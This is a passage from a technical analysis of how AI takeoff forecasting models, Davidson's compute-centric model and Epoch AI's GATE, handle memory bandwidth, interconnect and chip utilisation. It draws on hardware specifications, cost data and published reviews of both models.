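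Davidson expects it to be hard to spread training over many more chips. The share of AI chips in the largest run grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018, but he assumes slower growth after the wake-up because engineers would have to build infrastructure that distributes training efficiently. He writes that he does not know how long these problems will take to solve. In that passage he guesses a tenfold increase every two years, although his totals use a rate of about 75%, or tenfold in three years. He would not rule out a 100-fold increase in one year, or only a tenfold increase in four. The report lists as an open question how much engineering it would take to train on 1,000 times more chips than anyone had used before.

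Interconnect therefore enters the model only as part of a guess about a growth rate. No equation relates the size of a run to the bandwidth or latency of the network. Until a run reaches the 10% limit, the model treats each additional chip as equally useful, regardless of where it is or how many other chips it must exchange data with.

In the toy model with Davidson's best-guess gap, if the largest run could not increase its share of the world's chips, effective compute would grow by 0.4 OOMs a year from the start and takeoff would last ten years instead of eight. The fastest takeoffs depend much more on increasing that share. Open Philanthropy's summary attributes takeoffs of less than a year mostly to a small gap combined with plenty of room to increase the share, and to AI having already automated much of AI research. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one company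 buys most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and makes the largest run 100 times bigger. That would cross a gap of 2 OOMs almost at once, but only if a network could keep all those chips working on the same model.

### Running the AI

After training, the model calculates the number of AI workers by dividing the world's FLOP/s by the FLOP/s each worker requires. Davidson's central estimate is that AGI would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms, while the easiest 20% of tasks would need only 10¹⁵. The calculation has no separate requirement for memory capacity or bandwidth.

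Running AI usually takes far less of the available compute than training it, so the model has a large margin for error. Open Philanthropy's summary estimates that if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, there will be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies by the time it is trained. Even if memory bandwidth reduced that number a thousandfold, 10 billion copies could still run. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of runtime compute therefore rarely delays automation.

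The margin is much smaller if AGI is easy to train. In one example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, developers train AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months and then use 10% of that compute to run AI researchers, enough for 100 million of them. Davidson assumes that doubling software quality would by then take about 4 million researcher-years, so the first doubling would take a few weeks. If limited bandwidth cut the number of AI researchers to a million, the first doubling would take four years.

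The argument for abundant AI workers also depends on moving chips from training to running AI. Davidson calls this essential and expects it to be easy, since nobody would have to manufacture new chips. He lists the greater efficiency of running AI among the reasons his estimates are conservative. Running a model does take fewer operations than training it, about two per parameter for each token instead of six, but it may not take less time or money, because a chip's utilisation can be much lower in decoding than in training.

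### The $10 brain

Davidson leaves cost out of his definition of what AI can do. He argues that running the computational equivalent of a human brain already costs only about $10 an hour, so AI that can do a task will soon do it more cheaply than a person. The $10 figure comes from a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which matches the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with ten A100s, each providing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1 an hour.

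The footnote links to Google's GPU rental prices and, for the throughput, to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, a 2021 paper about training by Deepak Narayanan and colleagues. Davidson's throughput figure is about a third of the A100's advertised peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. That is a reasonable allowance for the losses in a training run, but he uses it to estimate the cost of running a brain-sized AI.

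The ten A100s can together read about 20 terabytes per second from memory. Decoding a single answer with 16-bit weights takes about one operation per byte read, so the ten chips would achieve only 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the brain's estimated speed. Matching the brain would then cost about $500 an hour. To lower that to $10, the chips would have to process about 50 tokens each time they read the weights. The $10 price is therefore more plausible for many identical workers served together than for one, as with Cotra's brain-sized model.

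The full model starts from a higher cost than the footnote. A requirement of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to 1,000 A100s, or $1,000 an hour, before any improvement in algorithms. Davidson assumes that an AGI does the research of about 60 people, so the cost is $17 an hour for each researcher it replaces. He gets 60 by multiplying a factor of 3 for not needing sleep or leisure, 2 for better motivation and 10 for thinking faster.

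The factor of 10 depends on data movement. Davidson cites a view that AGI could think 1,000 times faster than a person. He counts this as a tenfold gain over having 1,000 people work in parallel, because they would partly duplicate each other's efforts. To think faster, a single copy must finish each step sooner, including reading weights from memory and passing results between chips. More chips can add memory bandwidth, but they also add communication and do not remove the latency of each exchange. Without the speed advantage, an AGI would replace 6 researchers instead of 60, at about $167 an hour each.

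### Sensitivity to hardware returns

Davidson tested how much each input matters by moving it from a conservative to an aggressive value while keeping the others at his best guesses. Open Philanthropy's summary ranks the seven most important inputs for takeoff speed. Training requirements for AGI come first, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The returns to hardware research are not among the seven.

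This is partly because cumulative research responds slowly to higher spending, and a takeoff of three to five years leaves little time for that spending to improve chips. Manufacturers also have to produce the improved chips, while better software can run on existing ones immediately. The effect is small in the toy model. After the largest run reaches its maximum share of chips, hardware supplies about 39 percentage points of the 92% growth rate. Using the r of 4.3 from 2008–2018 instead of 5.2 would reduce this to 32 points, and crossing 3 OOMs would take 8.1 years instead of 7.5.

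The model could be sensitive to data movement even though it has low sensitivity to r. If bandwidth fell behind arithmetic, useful FLOP per dollar would grow more slowly, training runs would be harder to spread over more chips, and each chip would support fewer AI workers. A test that changes one input at a time cannot show the combined effect. Schneider-Joseph makes this criticism more generally, pointing out that an input's importance can depend on the values of the others. He asks Davidson to average over those values and to test inputs in pairs.

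None of the seven criticisms under separate headings in Schneider-Joseph's review concerns memory or interconnect. In the closest one, he objects to multiplying hardware by software. He compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, a fixed multiplier for software would understate the benefit of this one improvement about 150-fold. Correcting for this would make Davidson's predicted AI progress faster, whereas accounting for a lag in bandwidth would make it slower.

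## GATE: one stock of compute, with data movement named as a limitation

*GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) multiplies hardware by software, as Davidson's model does. Davidson estimates the growth of human investment from historical data, but in GATE an imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household.

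The planner spends far more on AI than anyone does today, because automating all labour would be so valuable. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the best AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho helped to develop GATE, and they treat such figures as a guide to its qualitative behaviour, not as forecasts. The model's hardware equations determine how much compute that money buys.

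### From dollars to effective compute

GATE describes hardware with two variables. H is hardware efficiency, the number of FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform. Q is the stock of compute, the number of FLOP per year that all existing AI chips can perform together. A third variable, S, is software efficiency, which converts physical FLOP into effective FLOP and starts at 1 in 2025. Effective compute is Q × S, and it changes each year as follows:

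change in effective compute = (growth rate of S × effective compute) − (30% of effective compute) + (chip investment × H × S)

The first term is the gain from better algorithms, the second is the loss from chips that fail or become obsolete, and the third is the contribution of new chips. Doubling S doubles effective compute at once, because better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, while doubling H improves only the chips bought from then on.

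Hardware efficiency grows through research:

g(H) = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

R is yearly spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets the initial growth rate at 27.5% a year, which doubles H every 2.5 years, as in Cotra's forecast. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending raises the growth rate by about 10%. The exponent φ makes further progress harder as H rises, and Λ falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches a ceiling.

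The ratio λ/φ plays the same role as Davidson's r, the return on hardware research. Epoch AI gives it his value of 5.2 in the model's documentation, but the defaults it first published, a λ of 0.14 and a φ of 0.0769, imply a ratio of only 1.8. The developers had calculated φ from a λ of 0.4 and then reduced λ to allow for rising research costs. The discrepancy matters because Epoch AI counts the return on hardware research among GATE's most influential parameters. That return was not among the seven most important inputs in Davidson's model.

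Both H and Q measure only arithmetic, so extra memory bandwidth leaves them unchanged, as it does Davidson's FLOP per dollar.

### A chip that never waits

Epoch AI bases the starting value of H on Nvidia's H100. At a price of $30,000, the calculation is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year ÷ $30,000 ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar

The documentation uses a price of $40,000, which gives 8 × 10¹⁷, and rounds this up to 10¹⁸.

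The throughput of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the H100's 16-bit peak, rounded up, and the parameter estimates include no adjustment for utilisation, so this calibration assumes that the chip runs at its peak all year. At the 30–50% utilisation typical of large training runs, a dollar would buy 3 to 5 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per year. Users can correct for this because GATE lets them choose any starting value from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹.

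Epoch AI does adjust another parameter, the compute available for running AI at the start of the simulation. Two estimates of the capacity of the world's AI hardware, based on chips' advertised performance, were about 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year. Epoch AI used a lower value, 10²⁸, because AI developers could not use all of that capacity. This reduces the initial pool of compute but does not change how much each new chip adds.

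GATE therefore measures the largest training run inconsistently. The starting value, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimates the arithmetic that Google's Gemini Ultra actually required, but GATE then adds the output of new chips at their peak speed, which overstates their contribution by a factor of two to three. At the initial growth rates of 27.5% for hardware and 70% for software, new chips offset this overstatement in about a year. The larger risk is that utilisation will fall as hardware improves, and GATE has no variable for this.

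GATE treats interconnect similarly. When explaining the cost of compute, its developers note that a large cluster needs high-speed links between its chips, along with cooling, power equipment, maintenance and specialised staff. But the starting value of H uses the price of a single chip, and no equation adds these other costs. If they doubled the cost per chip, H should start at half its default value, which would again be a fixed correction. To make networking more expensive as clusters grow, GATE would have to track the number of chips in the largest cluster, which it doesn't.

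### Which frictions could represent a bandwidth shortage?

GATE limits the growth of compute in four ways. The most important in the early years is the adjustment cost, which makes chips more expensive when the planner buys them quickly. Let x be the capacity bought in a year as a share of the existing stock. With the default settings, the price relative to the normal one is:

price multiple = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

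| New capacity per year, as a share of the stock | Price multiple |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% (replaces chips lost to depreciation) | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

If the stock is 10²⁸ FLOP per year, the default initial investment of $200 billion would buy about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP per year of new capacity, a sixteenth of what it would buy at normal prices. If the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on chips, which is 125 times as much, it would get only about four times as much capacity.

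Epoch AI justifies this steep curve by citing the complexity of the chip supply chain, including advanced packaging and factories that take about two years to build. The curve could also reasonably represent a shortage of memory chips or network equipment during a boom. If memory manufacturers cannot keep up with orders, AI chips become more expensive until production catches up.

The curve cannot represent a lasting gap between bandwidth and arithmetic. The price multiple falls towards 1 when expansion slows, but a chip with too little bandwidth for its workload stays short of it for as long as it runs that workload. The adjustment cost also affects only how many FLOP the planner can buy, and GATE treats every FLOP purchased as usable.

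Depreciation removes 30% of the stock each year. Epoch AI takes this rate from the 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average. Raising the rate would represent lagging bandwidth poorly, because older chips often have more bandwidth per FLOP. GATE counts Nvidia's older A100 as about a third of an H100, based on their peak FLOP/s. But the A100 reads memory about 60% as fast as the H100, so it decodes a single user's answer at about 60% of the speed.

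The third friction is the ceiling on H, 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, which is 100,000 times the starting value. Each tenfold improvement in H removes a fifth of its original growth potential, in addition to the effect of φ. The ceiling is based on *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which estimates how many operations per joule a chip could ever perform using CMOS, the technology behind almost all current chips. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵. GATE combines this with electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and spreads the cost over ten years.

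That estimate is for 4-bit numbers, whereas the starting value of H is for 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit ceiling would be about 10²². GATE's range for the ceiling, 10²¹ to 10²⁵, includes this figure.

Data movement could lower the ceiling further. Ho and colleagues count the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, but because they wanted an upper bound, their wire estimate mainly covers the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. This leaves out much of the energy used to move data. By their figures for current hardware, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules and reading a single bit from memory takes about 5,000, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 530 operations.

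An H100 at its balance point performs about 590 operations for each number it fetches, so on these figures memory traffic would use nearly as much energy as arithmetic. At the theoretical limit, if reading a bit still took 5,000 femtojoules, the chip would have to use each 4-bit number about 94,000 times before arithmetic consumed as much energy as memory. Memory will presumably become more efficient too, but the ceiling on H does not depend on memory efficiency.

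A user could lower the ceiling to account for data movement, which would make hardware progress slow down earlier. But this would affect training and running AI equally, even though decoding for a few users performs far fewer operations than training does for each number fetched from memory.

The last friction is a limit on the heat that computing can release without damaging the environment. Epoch AI multiplies the maximum energy efficiency by 1% of the energy the Earth radiates each year and gets 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. Usable compute is then:

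usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ heat limit)

This formula has the general form of a utilisation factor, because it separates existing compute from the compute that AI can use. At a stock of 10²⁹ FLOP per year, however, it removes less than a billionth of the total. A much lower limit would make the loss larger, but the loss would still depend on the world's total stock of compute, which is the wrong quantity. Time lost to memory depends on chip design and batch size, and time lost to communication depends on how many chips work on the same model.

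### Training and digital workers share one pool

Each year the planner divides the available effective compute between training and running AI. All training compute goes into a single run that lasts the whole simulation, and the run's size is the total compute put into it so far. Epoch AI argues that this simplification does little harm because a few large runs already account for most training compute, and because exponential growth makes recent additions much larger than earlier ones.

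GATE does not limit the share of the pool that this run can use. Davidson capped the largest run at 10% of the world's computing capacity. GATE's default pool supplies 10²⁸ FLOP a year, so the planner could make the initial run about 100 times larger in the first year by giving it half the pool. In the equations, chips in different data centres work as parts of one machine, and the connections between them cost nothing and cause no delay.

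Full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP in the default settings, but runtime compute can replace some of the training. A 100-fold increase in runtime compute, which lets the AI reason for longer or try more solutions, can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. GATE allows at most a 100,000-fold increase in runtime compute, equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP can be enough. By default, software efficiency multiplies physical FLOP by at most 10,000, so that run would need at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP. Data movement might prevent even a run of that size.

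The compute that is left runs what GATE calls digital workers. Their number on each task is:

digital workers = runtime compute for the task ÷ compute needed to match one human worker

The second quantity is the compute each worker requires, which rises with the difficulty of the task. The easiest task requires 10¹⁵ FLOP per year, an estimate based on early systems that recognised printed characters. The hardest requires 10²⁴, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain plus one or two orders of magnitude because brains are so efficient. If the largest training run is too small for a task, the requirement also rises with the square of the shortfall, so with a run one tenth of the necessary size, each worker needs 100 times as much compute.

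At its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP per year. Before any software progress, and with a large enough training run, it could support:

| Task | Requirement per worker, FLOP per year | Digital workers per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10¹⁵ | about 30 million |
| Halfway | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 1,000 |
| Hardest | 10²⁴ | about 1/30 |

These numbers assume that a chip performs as many useful FLOP in inference as GATE assumes for training. A chip that decoded for only a few users at a time would support far fewer digital workers, so a count based on memory bandwidth could be very different.

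GATE's parameter for the compute required per worker can partly correct for this. Raising that requirement tenfold for every task has the same effect on the number of workers as letting chips run AI at a tenth of the assumed utilisation. But the correction stays fixed for the whole simulation, while the true requirement in peak FLOP would keep rising if arithmetic continued to improve faster than bandwidth.

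Using one pool of compute also affects how large a model the planner chooses to train. A larger training run uses more compute at first but reduces the compute needed for difficult tasks, and the planner weighs the two as if a FLOP cost the same in training and at runtime. If low utilisation made a runtime FLOP five times as expensive, the planner should train a larger model and rely less on long reasoning, but GATE cannot make that adjustment on its own.

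### The limitation Epoch AI acknowledges

The GATE paper acknowledges part of this problem in its discussion of limitations, citing an estimate that data movement and latency could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, made that estimate in 2024 with David Schneider-Joseph, the reviewer of Davidson's model. The paper adds that a single measure of effective compute cannot separate work that more chips would speed up from steps that must happen one after another. In training, for example, each parameter update depends on the one before.

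The GATE paper concludes that automation could come earlier or later than the model predicts, and that the planner's investment could be wrong too. Data movement explains only why automation could come later, since a limit on training cannot bring it forward if everything else in the model is unchanged. Automation could come earlier than predicted because effective compute also treats all algorithmic progress as alike, whereas a new type of model might perform tasks that were previously out of reach while saving little compute on the old ones.

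The developers kept the single measure partly because it is simple and AI companies already use it. They also thought that researchers did not understand how efficiency gains relate to new capabilities well enough to model the two separately. Their main argument is that studies of scaling laws have found that the performance of AI models improves predictably with training compute, and few other factors predict it as well as compute does.

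That evidence supports GATE's link between compute and capability, but not its earlier step from dollars to compute, because scaling laws relate performance to the FLOP a training run performs. They would still hold if falling utilisation made each useful FLOP more expensive, or if latency made the next run impossible to finish in time. Adding a separate utilisation factor for new chips would therefore be compatible with the scaling laws and would not change the automation part of the model.

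GATE's default simulation predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider far too high, so the developers provided three optional changes that make the results less extreme. One makes research investment less productive, another makes investors unsure how much work AI can automate, and the third prevents workers from moving to tasks that AI cannot yet do. With all three in place, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho are reluctant to add more bottlenecks because they worry that this might amount to forcing the model to produce the result they want.

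None of the three changes alters how many useful FLOP a chip delivers, so GATE's robustness to them is not evidence of robustness to slow memory or networks. The worry about forcing the result is also weaker for data movement. Engineers can measure bandwidth and utilisation, so a modeller could set the size of this bottleneck without looking at its effect on growth.

### Reviews and later versions

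Epoch AI published two external reviews of GATE, and neither mentions memory bandwidth or interconnect. In his review on Epoch AI's website, the economist Ben Golub praises the model for recognising that better hardware improves only new purchases while better software improves the whole stock. He considers this distinction essential to the economics of investment and had not seen it in earlier models. He also asks the developers to justify their adjustment costs and to explain how the cost of running a model depends on its size.

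The question about model size is the closest either review comes to discussing data movement. Golub observes that the largest models usually have the highest price per token, whereas in GATE a larger training run can only reduce the compute a digital worker needs. He suggests that a larger model might need fewer tokens for the same problem. Memory complicates that explanation, because a chip has to read more weights per token for a larger model, and the saving in tokens has to outweigh the extra reads.

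Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more critical in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He asks whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories, which would reduce the adjustment costs. He also notes that GATE has no category for the compute developers spend on experiments, which he thinks is more than they spend on either training or useful work. Finally, he wonders whether including runtime compute affects the results. If it has little effect, GATE's omission of slow decoding would matter less than its omission of limits on training.

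Greenblatt's strongest objection is that GATE effectively leaves out superhuman performance, whether in speed or quality. It treats a digital worker as a quantity of compute, so ten slow workers count the same as one worker who thinks ten times as fast. GATE therefore cannot represent the possible benefits of faster thinking or the latency that would limit them.

Epoch AI has not published a version of GATE that changes any of this. As of November 2026, the model's documentation uses the same hardware equations and still measures H in FLOP per year per dollar. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) lists calibration against real-world data and adjustments to the equations as further work but does not announce a new release. An April 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also cites the original 2025 model.

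## Whether memory and networks have kept pace with arithmetic

A year after Cotra circulated her forecast, Lennart Heim criticised it for using FLOP/s per dollar as its only hardware input. In an appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, he argued that AI chips had a "processing overhang", meaning they could calculate faster than their memory and links could supply data.

Heim's criticism can move a forecast in either direction, because idle arithmetic is an overhang, a stock of resources that people already have but cannot yet use. Peak FLOP/s overstates what today's chips can do. But a new chip that improved only the memory would put some of the idle arithmetic to work, and an index of FLOP per dollar would show no progress.

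Heim's example was Nvidia's step from the V100 to the A100, which roughly doubled matrix multiplication speed, memory bandwidth and link speed but barely improved general 32-bit arithmetic. A forecaster tracking 32-bit FLOP/s would have missed most of the gain. Heim advised forecasters to adjust peak performance for utilisation and to watch memory bandwidth more closely. He also suggested using the training times that manufacturers submit to MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, because these already include every delay. He did not estimate how fast the gap between arithmetic and memory was growing.

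### Growth rates from datasheets

That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Its main dataset covers 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023, with peak specifications taken from the manufacturers' datasheets. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends and resampled the data 1,000 times to get 90% ranges. It compared the results with a second dataset of 1,948 general graphics processors (GPUs) from 2006 to 2021.

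| Measure | Doubling time, AI chips | 90% range | Doubling time, general GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.3 years | 2.1–2.6 | 2.3 years |
| 32-bit FLOP per dollar | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.9 | 2.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 3–6 | 3.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 years | 3–5 | 3.6 years |

Arithmetic grew by about 35% a year and bandwidth by 18%. The ranges for these growth rates do not overlap, so the lag is unlikely to be due to which chips Epoch AI included. At these rates, the balance point (the number of FLOP a computation must perform per byte transferred to keep the arithmetic units busy) doubles every 5.2 years.

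The 32-bit trend understates the growth in arithmetic speed because AI developers have largely moved to 16-bit numbers, which recent chips process in dedicated matrix units. On average, these units are about eight times as fast as the same chip's 32-bit arithmetic, and on the H100 they are about 15 times as fast. Halving the size of each number only doubles how many numbers the memory can deliver per second, so the change of format widened the gap between arithmetic and memory by another factor of about four on a typical chip.

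Epoch AI did not fit a growth rate for interconnect, because chips use several incompatible types of link. PCI Express, the standard connection inside a computer, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, doubling every six years. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, reached 900 gigabytes per second on the H100, counting both directions. In the systems Epoch AI describes, data leaving the server over an ordinary network still passes through PCI Express, so NVLink does not speed up that step.

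Arithmetic performance has kept growing at its earlier rate. Epoch AI's dataset has since grown to more than 180 chips, and in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that 16-bit FLOP/s has grown 36% a year. Memory bandwidth now follows the 2023 trend less closely.

### Four chips at the same precision

Manufacturers tend to advertise each generation at the lowest precision it supports, which makes the newest chip look better than it would at equal precision. The table below uses 16-bit rates for ordinary matrices throughout. The memory bandwidths of the three newer chips come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That source lists only a 4-bit arithmetic rate for the B200, 9,000 trillion FLOP/s, and the 16-bit rate is a quarter of that.

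| Chip | Trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Link speed, each direction | FLOP per byte, memory | FLOP per byte, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.04 TB/s | 300 GB/s | 153 | 1,040 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 295 | 2,200 |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 206 | 2,200 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 281 | 2,500 |

Nearly all of the deterioration came between the A100 and the H100, when arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast, memory 1.6 times and links 1.5 times. From the H100 to the B200, arithmetic and memory both became about 2.3 times as fast, and links twice as fast. Memory bandwidth more than doubled in about two years, which would have taken four at the trend Epoch AI reported in 2023.

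The H200 is the kind of chip Heim had in mind. It has the same arithmetic units as the H100, so an index of FLOP/s would rate the two chips as equal, but it has 43% more memory bandwidth and can therefore decode text up to 43% faster for a single user.

NVLink also connects more chips than it used to, which the link speeds don't show. Nvidia's standard H100 server connects eight chips at full NVLink speed, and its racks of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) connect 72. Two chips that would once have exchanged data over the network between servers, at about 50 gigabytes per second, can now often do so at 900. For a model that fits in one rack, this is a much bigger improvement than the doubling in the table.

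Lower precision has mostly not changed the balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. At 4 bits, the B200's balance point rises to 1,125 FLOP per byte, but each number takes up a quarter of the space it does at 16 bits, so the chip has to perform about 560 operations per number fetched at either precision.

The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, breaks this pattern. A 72-chip rack of its predecessor, the GB200, performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A GB300 rack performs 1,080 quadrillion. Both racks have a total memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, so the balance point at 4 bits is 50% higher for the GB300. The 16-bit speed is the same, so whether memory fell behind between these two chips depends on which precision developers use.

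### The world's supply of bandwidth

Takeoff models need the growth of the world's computing capacity, which depends on how many chips of each kind people buy as well as how good the best chip is. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second from memory, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold per year. It multiplied quarterly sales of each chip by the chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimated the mix from news reports and statements by Nvidia's chief executive. Varying the assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best gave annual growth of 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold.

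Total arithmetic capacity has grown more slowly than memory bandwidth, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in one Epoch AI estimate and 3.4-fold in another. If these estimates are right, worldwide bandwidth per FLOP has risen by about 20% a year, whereas bandwidth lagged behind arithmetic in the 2023 study.

This is hard to reconcile with the specifications above, which show bandwidth per FLOP falling by nearly half between the A100 and the B200. The two estimates may cover slightly different periods, and chips from Google, Amazon and others may have shifted the average. The figures are good evidence that bandwidth has not fallen far behind arithmetic during the recent boom, but weak evidence that it has overtaken it.

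More recent data support the same conclusion. New computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, over the latest year, the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A model that tracked only FLOP/s would have missed more than half of that year's growth in capacity to run agents.

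One year of data is too little to establish a trend, and buyers were moving to 72-chip racks that year. If much of the gain came from that move, growth will slow once most of the world's chips are in such racks.

### What buyers pay for

If arithmetic were the main thing AI developers wanted from a chip, they would buy gaming cards. In 2023, Nvidia's best gaming card cost about a tenth as much as an A100 and was slightly faster at 8-bit arithmetic:

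| | A100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $15,000 | $1,600 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 624 trillion | 661 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.04 TB/s | 1.08 TB/s |
| Link speed, both directions | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s |

The A100 is ahead only in memory and communication, which suggests that buyers pay the extra $13,400 mostly for those. In Epoch AI's 2023 dataset, the chip with the most FLOP per dollar was also a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Epoch AI warned that some chips that look cheap by this measure may lack the link speed or reliability to work in a large cluster.

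Prices are imperfect evidence of what a feature costs to make, though. Nvidia had little competition for data-centre chips in 2023 and could not make enough of them, so part of the difference was profit.

Component costs avoid this problem. The memory beside an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates the following shares for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

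| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies, which do the arithmetic | about 13% | about 13% |
| Other components | 15% | 9% |

These are estimates because the contracts are private. Digital Today, a technology news site, gives a 90% range of 54–73% for the memory share in late 2025 when all the uncertainties are included. Logic dies, which do the arithmetic, make up only 13% of the component cost of an average chip, so memory costs several times as much even at the bottom of that range.

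FLOP per dollar therefore depends heavily on the price of memory, which has risen recently. The four designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that demand exceeded supply and prices spiked in early 2026. Because so little HBM goes to other uses, AI companies can get much more only if manufacturers expand production.

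The GB300 shows how an index of arithmetic per dollar can mislead. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, then dividing by price. On this measure, the GB300 is 32% better value than the GB200. Since it performs 50% more 4-bit operations per second, it must cost about 13% more. Its memory bandwidth is the same, so each dollar buys about 12% less bandwidth, but roughly a third more memory capacity, which neither the 32% nor the 12% figure includes. By late 2025, the GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in Epoch AI's data.

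### The case for keeping the index

The high price of memory also helps to justify using FLOP per dollar as an index. A chip's price covers its memory and built-in links as well as its arithmetic units. If manufacturers have to add more expensive memory to keep the arithmetic units busy, FLOP per dollar grows more slowly, so the index includes the cost of the bottleneck even though it doesn't measure memory or links separately. It fails only when manufacturers leave the bottleneck in place, as with the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic.

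A broader defence is that these models draw their trends from a period when bandwidth was already lagging. Davidson estimated the return on hardware research partly from GPUs released between 2006 and 2022. At the rates Epoch AI found for general GPUs, the balance point rose about fivefold over most of that period. AI progressed quickly anyway, because engineers used larger batches, smaller number formats and better software. On this view, extending the old trend also extends the lag and the adaptations to it, so a forecaster doesn't need to model either.

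Because Davidson's trend is for *peak* FLOP, this defence works only if utilisation held up while the balance point rose.

Memory and networks seem to have kept pace with arithmetic in training, judging by hardware utilization. Epoch AI's 2023 study cites a range of 20–70% for machine learning runs, from a 2022 analysis that predates the widespread use of the H100. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s in 2024, and *Deep Ignorance* reported 56% on a small H100 cluster in 2025.

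Comparing A100s with H100s gives a rough test of whether memory bandwidth limited these runs. A program limited by memory bandwidth would have almost twice the utilisation on an A100 as on an H100, because the H100's balance point is almost twice as high. If memory bandwidth had limited the Llama run, the same program would have reached about 73–83% utilisation on A100s, which is above the range in the earlier literature. The *Deep Ignorance* run would have reached 108%, which is impossible. Memory bandwidth therefore cannot have been the main limit on the *Deep Ignorance* run, and it probably was not the main limit on the Llama run.

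The main figure suggesting a decline in utilisation is the Beam model's 21% on B300 chips in 2026. It is only one run, and slow memory is not the obvious explanation, because the B300's 16-bit balance point is close to the H100's. But published figures can't rule out a decline, because developers rarely report utilisation for their largest runs, and the runs they do report differ in model design, cluster size and number format.

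Algorithmic progress is another part of the defence, but it is easy to overstate because takeoff models do not count techniques that save only data movement. They even count some as setbacks because they add operations. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, stores a compressed record of the earlier text, which the chip has to reread for every new token. The compression greatly reduces memory traffic, but Epoch AI estimates that it roughly quadruples the operations needed during decoding for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Training involves a similar trade-off when a chip discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later.

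The historical rate of algorithmic progress already reflects the extra FLOP that developers use to work around hardware limits. If they had to use a growing share of their arithmetic this way, measured progress would slow, but a forecast based on the historical rate would not include this slowdown.

### When the fitted relation would stop holding

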